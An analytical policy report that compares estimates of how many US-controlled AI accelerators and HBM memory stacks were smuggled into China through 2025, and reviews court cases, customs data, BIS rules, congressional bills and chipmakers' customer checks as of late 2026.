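In October 2023, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, guessed that only hundreds of controlled AI chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would enter China that year (CNAS (2023)). The center's later paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist (2025)), put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

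Most of that estimate comes from multiplying the number of sellers by what each one sells. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 Chinese distributors advertising banned Nvidia chips. Grunewald and Fist assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws each uncertain number at random many thousands of times and records the spread of results. Taking the middle of each range in proportional terms gives a similar answer:

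75 sellers × 130 chips × 12 months = 117,000 chips

They also gave a one-in-five chance that cloud companies acting as fronts were diverting much larger orders, which stretches the top of the range.

The weak point of the estimate is the volume per seller. In the press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, sellers averaged only about 200 chips a year, the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 sellers would have moved 15,000 chips. The rest of the 140,000 depends on their judgement that some sellers were far larger than the reported average. That is reasonable, since journalists had described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, but journalists are also most likely to hear about large orders. Grunewald and Fist write in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips, but their model only makes that more likely than not.

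They also searched three Chinese online platforms and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Sellers who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing:

(57 × 1,200) + (75 × 400) = 98,400 chips

This sum adds little independent support for a total near 100,000. Only some sellers on one of the platforms said how much stock they had, several brokers may have been advertising the same servers, and some listings were probably fake. The largest buyers would negotiate privately and not appear in the listings. The sum also measures what was on offer in December 2024, not what arrived during the year. Grunewald and Fist call the data unreliable and treat it mainly as evidence that a market exists.

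### A billion dollars in three months

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that April. It relied on sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025). Contracts are better evidence than advertisements because they record an agreed price and quantity. Epoch AI converts the sum into about 24,000 chips, many of them B200s, which are newer and faster than the H100.

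The finding may describe some of the same goods as the Super Micro case. US prosecutors say that $510 million worth of servers from that scheme went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, and the Financial Times repeatedly mentioned Super Micro's products. Prosecutors valued the servers at the manufacturer's price, but the newspaper counted Chinese sales. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) suggests that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times as high:

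$510 million × 1.5 = $765 million

$510 million × 2 = $1.02 billion

One scheme could therefore account for most or all of the newspaper's minimum. If price premiums were as small as Grunewald and Fist found in 2024, the overlap would be closer to half. Determining the actual overlap would require matching serial numbers, but adding the two figures together would be a mistake.

### Counting diverted chips and resold ones

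Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of the controlled chips that reached China in April 2026. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. To compare different chips, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and an older A100 as about a third of one.

Epoch AI reached its estimate by two methods. The first uses indictments and investigative reporting to count chips that went missing outside China. A dozen cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of that computing power comes from two cases, the Super Micro scheme (141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000). The Megaspeed figure represents about 50,000 unaccounted-for GPUs, the difference between the 136,000 the company reportedly imported and the roughly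 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at the company's sites. The missing GPUs are not necessarily in China, and Epoch AI's model allows for any number from zero to 50,000 having gone there.

The two cases may also overlap. Epoch AI treated them as separate because reporting suggested that Megaspeed had other suppliers. The December 2026 indictment makes that separation less certain because it alleges that Super Micro's co-founder arranged further orders on Megaspeed's behalf.

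Epoch AI then had to allow for smuggling that nobody had detected. A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on this step. Suppose that three-quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the remaining 30,000 reached China, and that a fifth of the reporting is wrong:

(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 150,000 H100-equivalents

The true total is about 190,000 if investigators and journalists have found 80% of all diversion, 600,000 if they have found 25%, and 1.5 million if they have found 10%. Epoch AI uses 25% as its central assumption, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the top of its range as 80% in the main text and 60% in a note. Accelerator smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than tax evasion, and no data on chips exist to show which.

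The other method counts sellers inside China, largely as Grunewald and Fist did. For the period of the US ban on the H20, Epoch AI allowed for much larger dealers, because the Financial Times had found one that reportedly sold $400 million worth of chips. Epoch AI also assumed that about 18% of smuggled chips never pass through a dealer reporters could find.

Counting diverted chips gives a central estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and counting sellers gives 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging simulated results. The combined range starts at 290,000, although the separate ranges start at 180,000 and 230,000. Averaging can justifiably narrow a range when the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. These estimates both use several of the same press reports, so the low end of the combined range is less certain than it appears.

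*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a lower central figure of 452,000. It adds a simulated 312,000 for 2025 to Grunewald and Fist's 140,000 for 2024. The same simulation had produced 240,000 for 2025 before the Super Micro charges of March 2026, which raised the estimate by 30%. ChinaTalk also counts each of the 140,000 chips as a full H100, while Epoch AI estimates that about a third were A100s and that the total was equivalent to only 103,000 H100s.

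| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Financial Times | About three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | None given |
| ChinaTalk | Mostly 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three research estimates are less independent than they appear in the table. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on Grunewald and Fist's work and used the Financial Times report. The rough agreement among the estimates shows that researchers reach similar answers when they read the same evidence.

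### Seizures, customs records and company accounts

Seizures are a poor basis for estimating how much hardware reached China. Seized goods never reached the buyer, so a researcher would have to know what share of shipments officers intercept. Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed, which would otherwise inflate its count.

Customs statistics offer a check that does not rely on smugglers talking to reporters. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the roughly $34,000 per GPU that Megaspeed paid, the gap would represent:

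$3.2 billion ÷ $34,000 ≈ 94,000 GPUs

Diversion would produce this pattern, because an importer can declare the servers honestly to Chinese customs and pay the tax, while the exporter in Malaysia has a reason to hide them. There are also innocent explanations. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next, so a server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can appear in one set of figures and not the other. The category also includes ordinary servers without accelerators. But the comparison misses undeclared goods and anything that travelled through Thailand or Singapore. It supports an estimate in the tens of thousands of chips, which probably includes some of the same servers as the criminal cases.

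Import surges outside China are harder to interpret. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. That month's exports were worth about half as much as all the servers China recorded importing from Malaysia in two years. Most of the hardware probably stayed in Malaysia, or at least did not go on to China as declared servers.

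Grunewald and Fist made a similar argument from Nvidia's accounts. Singapore provided 18% of the company's revenue in 2024, which seems far more than the region's few AI companies could account for. But Nvidia assigned that revenue by billing location, not by where the chips went. Southeast Asian data centres also serve customers elsewhere. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could access about a million H100-equivalents through data centres abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia, so strong demand there is not in itself a sign of smuggling.

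At the other extreme, C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, searched trade records for individual diverted shipments and found 50, worth about $13.4 million. It covered only six months and counted only chips that the documents named, so it would have missed an accelerator labeled as an adapter.

### What courts have established

Alan Hao Hsu's plea agreement covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, according to Epoch AI. The Florida indictment lists 400 exported A100s, and one of its four defendants has pleaded guilty:

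1,776 + 400 = 2,176 chips

That is about 0.5% of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's central estimate. Ting-Wei Sun's guilty plea in the Super Micro case could raise the total considerably, but the quantities he admitted to are not public. If a court accepted that all $510 million of servers in that indictment reached China, that would add about 16,000 chips by Epoch AI's conversion and bring the share to 4%.

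The gap does not show that the estimates are inflated, because several trials are still to come, some defendants are fugitives, and US courts cannot reach the buyers in China. But the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's case list are not a proven minimum. Epoch AI calls that figure neither a ceiling nor a floor, though it is almost certain that the true total is higher.

### Compared with what China bought or made

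ChinaTalk's figures allow a rough comparison with other sources of computing power:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

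Smuggled chips make up about a quarter of the computing power inside China on these figures, or about a third on Epoch AI's.

Chinese buyers lawfully purchased nearly 2 million chips, far more than were smuggled, and about 1.5 million of them were H20s. Each H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100 because Nvidia limited its computing speed, but its fast memory makes it much better at running finished AI models than that figure indicates. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore exaggerates the importance of smuggling for some uses.

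Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents in the figure for Chinese companies, and many of its accelerators contain foreign memory and TSMC dies obtained through Sophgo. Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without those dies. If diverted components count as controlled hardware, they may have given China about as much computing power as smuggled accelerators did. ChinaTalk's Huawei total may be somewhat high, because it includes 600,000 older Ascend 910Bs, twice the number Epoch AI used to estimate Huawei's memory consumption. Using the lower number would remove about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

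None of these estimates covers smuggling in 2026, when the lawful supply could have changed most. The January rule on the H200 could permit exports of up to one million chips, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so sales on that scale would exceed Epoch AI's central estimate for all earlier smuggling. The one million figure is a possible limit, not a count of deliveries. ChinaTalk left pending H200 orders out of its total because nobody had confirmed them.

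### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia told the Financial Times that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the company also called data centres built from smuggled products "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because Nvidia supports only authorized products.

Hsu's guilty plea less than three months later weakens the first objection. Nvidia may still have been describing its own knowledge accurately, because it sells mostly through other companies, and Grunewald and Fist argue that US law gives exporters little incentive to find out where their chips end up.

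The second point is stronger, but it concerns how useful the chips are, not how many arrived. A large AI system needs spare parts, software updates and engineers who know the hardware. ChinaTalk accepts that it is unclear how well smuggled chips work in large clusters, and it does not deduct chips that have since failed. The smuggled computing power in use must therefore be lower than the totals, though nobody knows by how much. The repair trade in Shenzhen suggests that buyers do have trouble with their chips but consider them worth paying to repair.

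### Memory shipped after the ban

The chip estimates include a good deal of HBM, because every smuggled accelerator carries some. An H100 has five working stacks, an H200 six and a B200 eight. Taking six as a rough average, Epoch AI's central figure implies:

466,000 chips × 6 stacks ≈ 2.8 million stacks

Those stacks arrived attached to powerful processors, and no comparable figure exists for memory attached to decoys. Patel and colleagues gave no separate quantity for the alleged CoAsia–Faraday shipments, and The Information's sources gave none for the 2026 route.

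CoAsia's revenue can give only a conditional upper limit on how many HBM stacks it sold, because SemiAnalysis charted the surge in revenue without stating how much of it came from HBM. The table shows how many stacks each $100 million of extra revenue would represent if all of it came from HBM, at the two HBM2E prices used earlier.

| Price per stack | Stacks per $100 million | Accelerators with eight stacks |
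|---|---|---|
| $140 | 714,000 | 89,000 |
| $240 | 417,000 | 52,000 |

Faraday's accounts limit how many times to apply the table. Its extra sales in the first half of 2025 came to about $200 million, which also had to cover logic dies and packaging. Adding $150 a stack for those, the low-cost assumption used earlier for the 2026 route, gives:

$200 million ÷ ($240 + $150) ≈ 510,000 stacks

$200 million ÷ ($140 + $150) ≈ 690,000 stacks

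That would be enough for 64,000 to 86,000 Ascend 910Cs, before losses from removing the memory. By ChinaTalk's conversion, these would have the computing power of about 49,000 to 66,000 H100s, or at most a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled accelerators. This is an upper bound on what Faraday's extra sales could have supplied, and it does not establish that any stack went to China. The bound would be too low if the customer bought the memory directly from CoAsia and sent it to Faraday only for packaging. Faraday's collapsing margin suggests otherwise, because memory owned by the customer would not have passed through Faraday's accounts.

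The 2026 trade could involve a lot of money and still supply few accelerators. At the Shenzhen broker's price of $4,000 a stack, $100 million would buy only 25,000 stacks, enough for about 3,100 accelerators with eight stacks each.

The available data are not yet good enough to estimate the smuggled memory by adding up what Huawei's accelerators contain and subtracting the old stockpile and Chinese production. The 2026 production forecasts by Patel and colleagues for CXMT and by Grunewald and Akula for all Chinese makers differ by about 5 million stacks. That gap is several times the most generous upper limit for the Faraday route, so an error in the production forecast could easily make the estimate miss the whole trade or show smuggling where there was none.

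## What did governments and companies do about it before November 2026?

Stan reports that the exemption used in the decoy scheme was still open in November 2026, a year and a half after SemiAnalysis described the scheme. No penalty or charge against CoAsia, Faraday or SPIL appears in public accounts, nor does any BIS guidance on what "dominant function" means. Officials and lawmakers focused mainly on the trade in finished accelerators, which was larger and better documented.

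### Why the method could return

SemiAnalysis believed by September 2025 that the shipments had ended, and its reporting may have reduced the pressure to act. HBM3E was also cheap in China that autumn, so most smugglers had little reason to try. When the price rose, the exemption was still available to anyone who had read the rule or the coverage of it.

The December 2024 rules gave exporters eight new red flags to look for, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. But red flags only help if exporters can see them, and a decoy order looks much like any other small chip project.

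The US was loosening other parts of its policy. BIS eased its policy on the H200 in January 2026. It had already suspended the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed firms. Grunewald and Akula describe the suspension as part of trade talks with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it until 10 January 2027. The rule would have made it harder for Huawei to order memory through a subsidiary, but it would have affected the design firm in the November reports only if a listed company owned most of that firm.

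BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies dealt with buyers of powerful processors, so it did not address the decoy scheme. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), an enforcement gap of about 18 months may have preceded the guidance, though Trump administration officials disputed that there was a gap.

### The advice of February 2026

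Grunewald and Akula's article in AI Frontiers, an online magazine, made four recommendations that apply directly to packaged memory. The first was to warn chipmakers, packaging houses and other suppliers to watch for HBM attached in a way that makes it easy to remove. Such a warning would cost little and would make it harder for a supplier to claim ignorance later, because US export rules can treat a company that ignores obvious signs as if it knew.

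The proposed wording fits the weak-solder scheme that SemiAnalysis suspected, but it would miss a decoy that a packaging house had assembled in the normal way. A broader warning could mention two other signs. One is a lot of memory bandwidth for very little computing power, which the packaging house can see from the design. The other is a designer that orders HBM in volume but has no customers for its processors, which the memory maker or its distributor is better placed to ask about.

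They also asked BIS to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies had knowingly broken the rules. Even without a prosecution, BIS would have learned from an inquiry whether it needed to rewrite the exemption or only enforce it.

The third recommendation was to pay whistleblowers rewards out of penalties and let them report anonymously. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner had proposed such a programme in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in April 2025, the month SemiAnalysis published its allegation. Tips have already mattered in both the New Jersey relabelling case and Singapore's fraud inquiry.

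A reward might work especially well against decoys, because so few people know the plan and nothing in the package reveals it. Suppose a company unlawfully exported 10,000 stacks worth $4,000 each, and the government imposed the maximum fine of twice the value. If the informant received a tenth of the fine, the reward would be:

10,000 × $4,000 × 2 × 10% = $8 million

A reward paid out of penalties would tempt most employees and quite a few partners, but the fine can be hard to collect. A small design firm with no real product may have almost nothing to seize, so the reward would be worth much more to someone who could implicate a large packaging company or memory maker.

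The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act is not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defence bill in December 2026.

### Was BIS short of money or of will?

Grunewald and Akula's last recommendation was to grant the president's request for a BIS budget of $303 million. They describe this as a 60% increase, which implies a budget at the time of:

$303 million ÷ 1.6 ≈ $189 million

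That is less than the $252 million penalty that Applied Materials alone agreed to pay BIS the same month. Grunewald and Akula call the agency's enforcement "heavily resource-constrained", which is clearly a serious problem for tasks that take trained staff, such as visiting data centres in Malaysia, tracing payments and comparing serial numbers. Smugglers can also set up new companies faster than agents can investigate the old ones.

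A lack of money is a poor explanation for why the exemption survived, though. Rewriting a technical note, or publishing a page of guidance on it, would have needed only a few lawyers and engineers, and BIS issued several longer documents in the same period. Officials more likely considered the problem solved or too small to act on, or did not want to burden the lawful companies that use the exemption. Nobody at BIS has publicly explained the choice.

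There are also signs of disagreement inside the government about how hard to enforce the controls, which a larger budget would not settle. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced that its new rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. A few days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled a chip diversion investigation involving Nvidia.

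### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule took effect 17 days after The Information's story. The law firm Wiley calls it "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so it was not a response to the memory report. The rule mainly targets the renting of accelerators abroad, which BIS had treated since 2009 as outside export controls.

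Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also adds a licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries it describes as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. This closes much of the legal gap that made Singapore and Malaysia convenient for the server schemes, since an order there no longer looks lawful just because the buyer isn't Chinese.

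Government and company responses hardly addressed memory. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the data-centre control leaves out HBM, which is reasonable because an HBM stack on its own cannot compute anything for a remote customer. Neither the firm's list of the rule's changes nor BIS's own summary includes the exemption for co-packaged chips.

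The part closest to the decoy scheme tightens the foundry rule of January 2025. BIS had let a foundry or an approved packaging house rebut that rule's presumption about chips made at 16 nm or below by attesting to a low transistor count. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that neither option is now open to designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in the five countries with the new licence requirement. These designers must be approved or authorized themselves.

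According to 이, the purpose is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a shell company in Southeast Asia and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make AI chips for it in pieces small enough to stay under the transistor limit. That would have made it harder to repeat an order like Sophgo's through a new firm in Singapore.

The rule does much less to stop decoys. The restriction depends on where the designer is based and who owns it, so a Taiwanese or South Korean design firm without a Chinese parent can still use an approved packaging house, even if the chip is packaged in Malaysia. A decoy made on an older process, such as 28 nm, would avoid the presumption. Such a die might struggle to run HBM3E at full speed, but that would matter to the smuggler only if someone tested the decoy.

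### Location checks and the bills in Congress

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval that the measures needed before congressional leaders could attach them to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They were not yet law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, relays Bloomberg's account of the three bills:

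| Bill | Main effect | Likely effect on smuggled memory |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad | None on loose stacks or weak decoys |
| AI Overwatch Act | No Blackwell-class chips for China for at least 18 months | May raise demand, if buyers turn to Huawei |
| MATCH Act | Tighter limits on foreign chipmaking equipment and its servicing | May prolong China's HBM shortage |

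The last column is an inference from how the trade works, and the bills' sponsors have not predicted it. Two of the bills could make smuggled HBM more valuable without making it harder to smuggle. The MATCH Act would probably have a slow effect, because CXMT already has enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027, according to an analysis that Grunewald and Akula cite.

The Chip Security Act deals most directly with diversion. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after it became law to require a security mechanism for exported chips. The department could choose among several kinds, including periodic inspections and location signals.

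The usual way to check a chip's location is to send it a signal from a server in a known place and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes one millisecond for the round trip sets a limit on the distance:

200 × 1 ÷ 2 = 100 kilometres

A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little because the network may be congested. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to reliably tell Hong Kong from Shenzhen, though US rules treat both as China anyway.

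The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that they could of course do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions. As a cosponsor, Foster is not neutral, but Nvidia announced three weeks later that it would require location checks for many foreign customers, which makes his account easy to believe.

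Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal background, raises a more practical objection in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The bill refers to "periodic" inspections, which a company could predict. Rehman argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, or the company can move incriminating goods first. The Super Micro case supports this, since prosecutors say the defendants had time to set up dummy servers for two separate visits.

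None of these checks would track a stack of HBM. Memory cannot respond to a signal by itself, and the decoy processor that might have responded for it is thrown away in Shenzhen.

### Measures by other governments

In July 2025, before the United States imposed its new licence requirement, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export or transship high-performance American AI chips, with at least 30 days' notice. This gave Malaysian officials legal grounds to stop shipments of accelerators that otherwise complied with local customs rules, but it would not help them detect accelerators falsely declared as weaker processors.

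Taiwan had added Huawei and SMIC to its own control list a month earlier. A Taiwanese company now needs a permit from its government to supply either of them, but the buyers in the reported memory trade are mostly Huawei's customers, who may not be on any list. Singapore has relied on its ordinary fraud law, which also works better against server schemes than against decoys, because a designer who tells Samsung that the memory is for its own processor, and then attaches it to that processor, has said something misleading but partly true.

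The United States is now putting more pressure on these governments. BIS warned in the November rule that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that they could face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system. South Korea and Taiwan are not among the five countries singled out, although the reported memory route starts in South Korea and, in both the 2025 and 2026 accounts, uses packaging houses in Taiwan.

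### How the manufacturers checked their customers

Nvidia has tightened its checks several times, mostly after the schemes became public. Early in November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Before it allocates any chips, Nvidia also asks some cloud companies for a list of their customers and how much capacity each one needs, according to a report by The Information summarised in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026).

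On 30 November Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify where their products are. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the company will also keep visiting customers after delivery and is forming a team to test the national security risks of its products and customers. Fleet Intelligence currently monitors more than 100,000 GPUs; Megaspeed alone reportedly bought 136,000.

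Samsung and SK hynix have said less. In their reported assurances to The Information, they did not describe how they check a design firm that orders HBM. Checking is harder for them than for Nvidia in one respect, because a stack has no software to report its location and is built into another company's product. They could still ask the firm what its processor does, who has bought it and how many have been delivered, then compare the answers with the number of stacks ordered. A firm that kept ordering memory for a chip nobody appeared to use would soon struggle to justify its orders.

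The shortage also gives the memory makers leverage. Nvidia can demand customer lists because buyers are desperate for its chips, and they are desperate for HBM too. If an obscure designer of useless processors still got large amounts of top-grade memory, it may have paid well above the normal price or bought through a distributor that asked few questions. Either would be worth investigating, starting with the manufacturers' sales records.

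### The case against stricter rules

Lawful companies bear much of the burden of these controls. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He supported the aim but worried about "vilifying an entire region". 이 reports similar fears in South Korea, where six of the world's 24 approved packaging companies, including Samsung, are based. Small designers without approved status had been using these companies to clear their chips, and some may now take their orders elsewhere or abandon the orders.

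Closing the memory gap would create similar problems. The simplest fix would be to require a licence for every chip with HBM that goes to China, but this would also restrict slow networking and industrial chips that have a real use for fast memory. A limit on memory bandwidth relative to computing power would spare more of these chips. However, smugglers could use the limit to work out exactly how powerful a decoy has to be, and a slightly better processor might cost them little compared with six stacks at $4,000 each. BIS could issue guidance with examples instead of publishing a number, but honest designers would then be less certain about what they may ship.

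South Korea's cooperation is another concern. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, describes how SK hynix hoped to finance a possible $45 billion investment in New York partly with revenue from expanding a memory plant in Dalian, China, but the Commerce Department was reluctant to let it send American equipment there. Lee argues that Washington is placing heavy commercial burdens on the companies whose investment it wants, and that China's state media are already using the dispute to urge Korean firms to resist. This is a fair warning about equipment controls, but it applies less to a check on decoy orders, since neither Korean company says it wants that business, and having their memory found in Huawei's accelerators could hurt them far more than losing a few customers.

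Letting more foreign HBM into China would hold back Chinese memory makers but help Huawei, which needs HBM above all to build its own accelerators. Supporters of selling the H200 to China say that companies with access to good American chips will have less reason to buy Huawei's. By the same logic, cutting off foreign HBM gives Chinese memory makers a protected market. Grunewald and Akula, however, think the H200 policy can't work without strict memory controls. China was already trying hard to produce its own HBM, so closing the decoy route, whatever its size, seems unlikely to make it try much harder.

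### Should chip companies answer for diverted goods?

At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive acknowledged that computers containing its chips are being smuggled into China. In late November, Bong Young-shik, a professor at Yonsei University in Seoul, had told the Korean broadcaster YTN that US officials were discussing rules, modelled on banking law, that would make semiconductor companies responsible for illegal exports. EconoTimes' *Yonsei professor says Nvidia case exposes US export control gap* (2026) cites only this interview for the claim. Bong did not name the officials, and there is no published proposal.

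He said the Treasury wanted Nvidia to explain how the alleged violations had happened, while the Commerce Department and President Trump preferred flexibility on chip sales. His account is plausible partly because the Treasury oversees the rules against money laundering and had just written a chip regulation for BIS. That regulation already requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership.

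American banks have to identify their customers, watch for suspicious transactions and report them. The government can fine a bank that fails to do this even if its managers knew of no crime. A chip exporter's liability often depends on what it knew or had reason to know, so a company can benefit from not asking. If exporters had the same duties as banks, Samsung could be at fault for selling HBM to a designer with no customers even if nobody at Samsung suspected smuggling.

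That would apply to the decoy scheme when someone orders the memory, and BIS would not need to decide a package's dominant function. It would also be expensive. Banks employ large compliance departments and often drop small or foreign customers they find too much trouble to check. If memory makers did the same, small chip designers in Taiwan and South Korea would probably lose their supply first, though nearly all of them have nothing to do with smuggling.
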